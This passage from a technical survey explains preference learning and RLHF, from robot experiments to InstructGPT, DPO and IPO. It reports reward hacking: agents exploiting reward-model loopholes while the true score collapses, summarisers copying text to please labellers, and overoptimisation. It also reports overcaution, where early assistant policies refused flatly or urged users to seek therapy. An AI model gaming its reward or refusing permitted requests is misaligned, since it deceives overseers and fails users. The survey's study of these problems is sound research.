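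When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a program can instead assign a probability to each possible set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues applied to robots in 2017, picks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability before rescaling.

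Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that this rule can favour questions nobody can answer. Suppose a robot could carry plates at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the range in half, but the two clips look the same. Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the *information gain*,

$$H(q)-\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q\mid w)\big],$$

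where $q$ is the answer, $w$ is the set of weights and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. $H(q)$ is high when the program can't predict the answer. The subtracted term is high when even a person with known preferences would hesitate.

Suppose a user wants the robot to move either fast or slowly, and the program gives each possibility a 50% chance. The program can show two nearly identical clips, in which case any user picks at random. Or it can show a fast clip and a slow one, in which case the user picks the one that matches their preference 95% of the time.

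| | Nearly identical clips | Fast clip and slow clip |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of each answer | 50% | 50% |
| Probability removed by either answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Program's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| User's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Probabilities afterwards | 50% and 50% | 95% and 5% |

Volume removal gives the two questions the same score. With nearly identical clips, either answer halves the probability of both hypotheses, and rescaling restores the original probabilities. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is always an optimal question under volume removal. The method works in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at a different, local optimum. Ensemble disagreement would avoid this mistake, since every model in the ensemble gives each of two identical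 clips a 50% chance of being preferred.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested the questions on people, 15 with simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 with a real Fetch robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions. The study with the real arm measured only how easy the questions were, because finding the arm's best motions would have taken too much computation. The method also includes a stopping rule, which assigns each question a penalty and ends the questioning when no remaining question is informative enough to outweigh its penalty.

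These calculations need a few known features and an accurate model of how people answer. When the reward is a neural network, an ensemble is a rough substitute, and the evidence for it is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over random choice on Atari games, and the ensemble slowed their reward-model updates. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that selecting uncertain pairs helped with a simulated four-legged robot but made no difference on two simpler tasks. One possible reason is that reward models can disagree about clips that have little bearing on what the policy does next, so answers about those clips may do little to improve the policy.

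### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The agents never received the task's true reward, and the researchers blacked out the score on the game screen. Hired workers read a short description of each task and compared pairs of clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds, taking 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average. For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on the true reward and others on labels from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

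On the simulated robots, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as program labels, depending on the task. They did better than program labels only on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had asked workers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 program labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that this is because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually leads to success, which gives the agent earlier guidance. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled the clips for two of the eight tasks.

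The Atari games were harder. On Pong and BeamRider, training on 3,300 program labels came close to training on the true score, but on Space Invaders and Breakout no number of labels tested was enough. Training on the 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer program labels. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes other cars, so it rarely scores. The workers favoured any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels beat an agent that a similar algorithm trained on the true score.

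The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

The benchmark results are limited evidence about human judgement because the workers were often applying a rule they had been given. For the one-legged robot, the instructions told them to judge first by the rightward movement of its centre and to break ties by the centre's height. They were also told to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which is close to asking for summed reward. The backflip is a better test of whether the method serves its purpose, although the researchers supplied those labels themselves and could judge the result only by watching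 it.

#### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, using program labels. When they replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, performance fell, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clips, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

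Another variant trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward instead of learning from comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training caused the most striking failure. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Early clips show an untrained player, so the labels probably contain a lot of information about missing the ball and little about beating the opponent. The normal procedure for robots collects a quarter of the labels on clips of the untrained policy and the rest during training, at a decreasing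 rate, as the behaviour changes.

Ibarz and colleagues found the same weakness when they took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the score collapsed. If people keep labelling during training, they can mark such behaviour down once it becomes common. A small number of labels therefore has to be spread over the run, although this requires a person to be available for longer.

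### Getting more out of each label

Comparisons are of little use until the agent does something worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explores at random almost never reaches anything valuable, so all its clips are about equally bad. Ibarz and colleagues therefore added demonstrations. The agent first imitates an expert player, then improves by training on a reward learned from comparisons of its own clips. Some versions also generate labels without asking a person, by pairing an expert clip with an early agent clip and marking the expert's as better.

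With up to 6,800 labels on nine games, mostly generated by a program, this combination beat pure imitation on seven. It surpassed human play on Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and without them the agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. But the expert was relatively poor at Enduro, and the demonstrations made the agent worse at it. In Breakout, the expert never used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall, so the labels derived from the demonstrations taught the agent to prefer weaker play.

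PEBBLE reduces the number of human labels needed without using demonstrations. Earlier systems mostly trained the policy on fresh experience and then discarded that experience, because its rewards came from an outdated reward model. PEBBLE stores every step and recalculates all the stored rewards each time the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from old experience. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the computation needed for this relabelling the method's main limitation, but the relabelling takes no extra human time.

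PEBBLE also has the agent explore before anyone labels anything. During this phase the reward for reaching a state $s$ is

$$r(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert,$$

where $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those already visited. States far from earlier ones earn more, so the agent builds up a varied set of movements, and the first clips a person sees are no longer random twitching.

With 1,400 labels from a program, PEBBLE performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer learning algorithm did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further.

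Lee and colleagues also labelled some clips themselves. They taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons; Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Neither team scored the backflips, and the two systems differ in several ways, so the eighteenfold reduction is only a rough indication of how much less feedback the newer method needs. The result was clearer on a standard walking task, where an agent trained on the benchmark's reward earned the maximum score while using only one leg. An agent trained with 200 human comparisons learned to walk on both legs.

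*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds labels without human input. When the reward model gives at least a 99% probability (99.9% on some tasks) that one of two unlabelled clips is better, the program records that prediction as a *pseudo-label* and trains the model on it. Training on the same clips would change the model little, because its prediction is already within 0.01 of the label. The program therefore also crops each clip at random before training and keeps the label. The model's prediction may be less confident for the shorter clips, and training pushes it towards the prediction for the full clips.

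On a simulated manipulation task, SURF reached a success rate of about 100% with a few hundred labels, while PEBBLE alone reached about 50%. The labels came from a program that never made mistakes, which is the easiest case for this method. If the reward model has confidently learned the wrong feature, as in the causal confusion described earlier, pseudo-labels will repeat the error. Cropping can also remove the moment that decided the preference, such as a plate being dropped at the end of a clip. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model on unlabelled clips and found no significant improvement, so the gain may depend on details of the method.

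### What simulated teachers leave out

Simulated labellers make experiments fast and let researchers measure success exactly, since their labels and the final score come from the same true reward. But a labeller that is never wrong is unrealistic. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore built simulated labellers with different faults and used them to test PEBBLE and the updated version of the 2017 method on two walking and two manipulation tasks.

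| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Noisy | Picks by the Bradley-Terry rule, so it often errs on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 90% of the weight of the one after it |
| Undecided | Calls a pair equal if the rewards are close |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |

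Both methods did fairly well when every label was correct, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. On the four-legged robot, the undecided and skipping teachers were more useful than the perfect one. A likely reason is that a forced choice between two nearly equal clips makes the reward model push their scores apart. Letting people answer "about equal" or "can't tell" is easier on them and may also improve the data.

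The benchmark's teacher judges by summed true reward, with one fault added at a time. Its mistakes are random, whereas human errors are often systematic. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human labellers seem to have favoured clips in which the agent explored in a promising direction. This created false rewards that trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour. The labellers also penalised dying in Montezuma's Revenge, although the game's score does not. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than agents trained on program labels in Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong, and better only in BeamRider.

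Simulated teachers also use information that people can't see. The standard robot tasks penalise large motor forces, which don't show on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties from the true reward. Simulated teachers also can't detect flaws in the benchmark. One that used the walking task's reward would have had no basis for marking down the one-legged walk that Lee and colleagues corrected with 200 human comparisons.

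### Human labels on a real robot

A physical robot can't practise for millions of steps, which changes the balance between labels and experience. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka robot arm to put toast on a plate using 148 demonstrations and 128 of the robot's own attempts. People compared 295 pairs of full-length videos. With so few attempts, they could watch a large share of what the robot did.

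A single overall preference was often hard to give. In one attempt the robot might use the spatula but drop the toast, and in another it might pick the toast up with its gripper, which is unhygienic. Torne and colleagues let people name criteria in their own words, such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better attempt on each. People gave over 1,477 labels for the 295 pairs, using 41 different names for the criteria. Each label took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because people could judge several criteria after watching a pair once.

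A single reward model takes the video and the name of a criterion and returns a score. It starts from a pretrained vision-language model, but people supply all the labels. The reward model scores every recorded attempt on a chosen set of criteria, and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions when given those scores as text. At run time, the operator prompts the policy with high scores. The robot then makes new attempts, people compare them, and the cycle repeats.

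Torne and colleagues ran 20 trials per method on each of four tasks. The table compares their method with imitating the demonstrations plus successful attempts, and with training the same kind of policy on overall preferences. The overall-preference policy received about as many labels as their method did on three tasks. On the shorts task it received fewer labels, but people spent more time providing them.

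| Task | Imitation | Overall preference | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |

The average success rate was 75% with separate criteria, against 37% for imitation and 34% for overall preferences. The cube task exaggerates the difference, because only the policy with separate criteria could be steered towards the requested one of three bowls, and the others scored near chance. Without that task the averages are 73%, 40% and 39%, still a large gap, although the standard errors on individual tasks are as high as 11 points. People chose their own criteria only for the toast task. The other tasks used fixed lists, so most of the evidence supports judging several criteria separately, regardless of who chooses them.

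The same paper's results in simulation are more mixed. On a task of putting two objects in the right containers, separate criteria reached 84% and overall preferences 79%, a difference well within the error. On another task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg, but its demonstrations were fast only for the left-hand peg. The policy with separate criteria combined the correct peg with the faster speed, finishing in about 253 steps, compared with 392 for overall preferences.

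### Reasons and diverse users in simulation

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* collected reasons from people, whereas Hwang and colleagues' experiments used reasons generated by a program. People labelled 350 pairs of clips from a two-dimensional driving simulator and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". Adding the learned reward, at a weight of 0.2, to a hand-written reward for reaching the goal without a collision raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. The baseline was the hand-written reward alone, so the gain measures the value of the human feedback as a whole, not how much the reasons contributed.

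A robot sold to many people raises the pooling problem again, with very few labels per person. There is too little data to learn a separate reward for each user. Separate rewards also produce a separate policy for every user, and testing each one is a burden where regulators require it, as with medical exoskeletons in the United States. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose learning a few rewards that each represent a group of users.

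The PREC program first learns a general description of the robot's movements from all users' unlabelled trajectories. It then assigns each user to the reward that best explains that user's labels, refits each reward mainly to its own group's labels, and repeats both steps. Users from other groups keep a small weight in each fit so that a small group's reward doesn't overfit. Finally, PREC trains one policy per group.

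Kim and colleagues tested this with 30 simulated users on four simulated walking and running robots. Each user marked 50 or 100 short segments as good or bad, based on how much that user valued each of three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency. With three or five groups and error-free labels, PREC satisfied users more than one shared reward or 30 separate ones did, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. This advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels, using the faults from B-Pref. But the simulated users differed only in how much they valued the same three qualities. Real users may care about qualities that no designer listed, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

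## Training language models on human comparisons

Preference learning is simpler when the behaviour is text. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. The policy generates an answer, the reward model gives it one score, and the episode ends. The policy still generates the answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the learning algorithm has to determine which tokens contributed to the score.

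The policy also starts out competent. Unlike an untrained Atari agent, a pretrained language model already produces behaviour worth comparing, so even the first labels are useful. But training it only to maximise a learned score can destroy its fluency.

### Three stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages. Most later work follows the same plan.

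The first stage is *supervised fine-tuning*. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce these answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation is limited because its loss doesn't distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from a harmless one, such as a different synonym.

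The second stage is reward modelling. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked 4 to 9 answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update prevented the overfitting. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable.

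In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains the supervised model further on about 31,000 prompts, which need no human labels. The usual algorithm is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. This stage made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this decline by mixing pretraining text into the updates, and labellers liked the answers just as much.

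### The KL penalty

The third stage doesn't maximise the learned reward alone. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, and is one defence against the fall in true quality that heavy training can cause. It also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

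The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

We can show this by solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second has its maximum, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

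So the optimum is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% |

At $\beta=1$, the best answer isn't the most likely one, because the starting model rarely gave it. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

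Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text because there are too many possible continuations. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{113}$ continuations of 24 tokens. PPO therefore searches for the optimum by trial and error. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a known reward and a small model to estimate how close PPO gets to the optimum. After 2 million sampled continuations, the policy was still far from the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

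An accident in the same project shows the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The text stayed natural while training pushed the policy toward the lowest-rated content. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

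How much penalty a system needs is less clear. Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta=0.03$ and $0.1$ for summaries. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 for Anthropic's assistant. Their policies typically stayed below a KL divergence of 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by at most about 0.1 points, and they suspected it might be unnecessary.

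### The experiments that established the method

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 using the choices of labellers, who picked the best of four texts. In two of their tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Training with 20,000 labels did no better. For positive style, people also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on an automatic sentiment classifier's scores 77% of the time.

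Summaries needed more labels and gave a stranger result. These are the win rates of the policies trained with 60,000 labels, as judged by a majority of three people:

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

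This small model had apparently beaten human writers but lost to a rule that involves no learning. This happened because the policies mostly copied. Whole copied sentences made up 71% of their output on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Copying helped keep the summaries accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from the model that imitated reference summaries. But labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy, not copying, and they could check accuracy quickly by spotting copied sentences. The win rates therefore partly reflect labellers' use of copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy, which the policies learned to satisfy.

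Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve the quality of the labels. They collected them in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. The final data set had 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries written by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these labels to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

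Some of this advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which cover more of a post. Correcting for length lowered the win rate of a 6.7-billion-parameter version by about 5 points, to about 65%. The reward model seems to have rewarded length more than people did. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

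The models also summarised news articles well without any training on news, which suggests they had learned something more general than what labellers liked in summaries of Reddit posts. The experiment doesn't show whether comparisons were the best use of the money. The labels took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the imitation models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written.

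InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost any request a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

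Supervised fine-tuning alone improved on a well-prompted GPT-3, and reinforcement learning on the comparisons added a further gain. The test prompts came from users of early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the models hadn't simply learned the training labellers' tastes.

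Bai and colleagues at Anthropic skipped training on demonstrations. They first trained their 52-billion-parameter model to behave as if its prompt always contained some examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, then used only reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

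| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise treating this figure with caution. Training also improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on most standard language tests without examples in the prompt, while smaller models got worse.

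When workers tried to provoke harmful replies, they continued each conversation from the worse reply. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid and few thoughtful responses to harmful requests. A flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn, and some early policies advised users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

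### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs several large networks at once and has to generate new text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective can do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

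$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and we can calculate all of that reward except the last term from the policy's probabilities. The last term contains the sum nobody can compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. This means that comparisons don't determine the term, and we don't need to compute it.

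For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, what remains is the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

This is the usual reward-model loss, with the policy's own log ratios as the scores. The KL penalty is still present but, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, is implicit in the use of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

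Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger change when the implied reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could produce degenerate text. The size of $\beta$ determines how much the odds between the two answers must change to give a particular predicted preference. At $\beta=0.1$, a predicted preference of 73% requires the odds to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is about 10% per token when spread over an answer of 100 tokens.

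Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. When the task was to write positive film reviews, for which the true reward was known, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so PPO did worse because it optimised the objective less effectively. On Reddit posts, the language model GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

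Their dialogue experiment is weaker evidence. The only PPO model they had did no better than the base model, so they compared DPO with picking whichever of 128 answers a reward model scored highest, as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well or better.

#### When every label agrees

The proof that the two methods share an optimum assumes that the implied reward fits the true preference rates. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show what happens when the rates in the data are close to 0 or 1. If a share $p$ of labels prefers A to B, the optimal policy satisfies

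$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the fraction in brackets grows without limit. At $p=1$ the policy never gives answer B, however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree. A pair with only one label is always unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three randomly chosen labelers will all choose A 51% of the time.

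Ordinary RLHF has the same optimum in theory but mostly avoids the problem in practice. Regularisation keeps its reward model's scores finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy in the next stage. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation, which DPO removes. Stopping DPO early helps, but then the number of training steps limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, which $\beta$ was meant to do.

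Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which replaces the reward in the objective with a win rate: the chance that an answer beats one drawn from a fixed policy, usually the one that produced the data. A win rate can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the penalty. The resulting loss for each pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}{\pi(y^-|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

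where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. DPO keeps lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two answers, whereas IPO aims for a gap of $1/(2\tau)$ and penalises any overshoot.

The constant comes from a simple case. Suppose the data policy produces A and B equally often, and A always beats B. Half the time A is compared with another A, which counts as half a win, and half the time with B, so A's win rate is 75%. B's win rate is 25%. The difference is one half, and dividing by $\tau$ gives $1/(2\tau)$.

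For a starting model that also gives A and B equally often, these are the optimal probabilities of A:

| Labels for A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 71% | 62% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 52% |

The move from 99% to 100% hardly affects IPO, but under DPO it cancels the effect of $\beta$.

IPO also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which builds one variant of its training method on IPO, notes that IPO can therefore handle preferences that form a cycle. IPO does this by averaging how often an answer wins against answers from the data policy, which is a Borda count.

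IPO's target is a fixed gap measured relative to the starting model, so a policy can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this can happen if the starting model favours the rejected answer strongly enough. At $\tau=0.1$ the target gap is 5, so the rejected answer must start out more than $e^5\approx148$ times as likely as the chosen one. This is plausible when the chosen answer is much longer, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on simple problems with a handful of actions, so their experiments illustrate the theory but provide little evidence about which method trains the better language model.

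### Old answers or new ones

The original form of DPO is *offline*, meaning it trains only on a fixed set of answers that people have labeled, usually answers from the starting model. *Online* training collects labels on the current policy's answers as the policy changes. Reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model is in between, because the labels are collected beforehand but the reward model scores new answers from the policy throughout training.

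Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline labels at equal numbers, using PPO for both. The choice made no difference on the style tasks, where comparisons split 50–50 and 52–48. On summaries, the online policy won 65% of comparisons for news and 64% for Reddit posts, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. These figures come from single training runs, and the noise was considerable. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels lost 60% of comparisons to one trained with 30,000.

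Anthropic's comparison is better controlled. Bai and colleagues trained one assistant on 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the initial model and another on the same number drawn equally from the three sources in their table, using identical settings for both. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. Only a third of its data came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the test shows the value of labelling better answers in general, not of weekly updates specifically. The crowdworkers may also have improved as the project went on.

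DPO may do worse than reinforcement learning even when both use the same old labels, because its loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios. The loss is the same whether the chosen answer's log ratio rises by 10 and the rejected answer's doesn't change, or the chosen answer's falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 11. In the second case both answers have become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody labelled. Reinforcement learning would generate some of those answers and make the low-scoring ones less likely, but this only helps if the reward model can recognise bad answers unlike those it was trained on.

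On this reasoning, DPO should match reinforcement learning when the labelled answers resemble what the trained policy will write, and do worse when the policy has to move far from them. Ziegler and colleagues' results fit this, since summarisation needed new answers and a small change of style did not. A result from Rafailov and colleagues points the other way. When they tested their Reddit-trained policies on news articles, DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO only 26%. But that test changed the prompts, not how far training had moved the policy, and it involved one PPO model that is small by current standards. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still presented training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning as the standard framework, and DPO as the most notable alternative.

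DPO can use new answers too. After each round of training, the current policy can generate new pairs of answers for people to label, and the next round trains on those labels. The main obstacle is labelling. Ziegler and colleagues found that when labels arrived continuously, they often noticed poor labelling only after the reward model had trained on it, and they recommended collecting labels in batches between rounds of training. The comparisons also get harder as the policy improves. Anthropic's final reward model predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy on answers from the initial model, but only 67% on answers from the weekly policies.

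## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

A reward model can predict choices accurately and still be a poor target for training, as Tien and colleagues found with a feeding robot. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

The reward model learns from labels on the starting policy's answers, and it predicts preferences fairly well for answers of that kind. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, so the policy starts to write answers that were rare or absent in the labelled data. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi note in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the reward model then has to score text unlike its training data. It overrates some of the new answers and underrates others, but the policy learns to repeat the overrated ones and drop the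 rest. At first the real improvements outweigh these errors. Later the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called *overoptimisation*, and the endless Pong rally was an early case.

Optimising a learned reward hard does damage when errors in the scores favour some answers over others. An unknown constant in the scores does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

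### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise a reward is *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores each one, and the answer with the highest score is kept.

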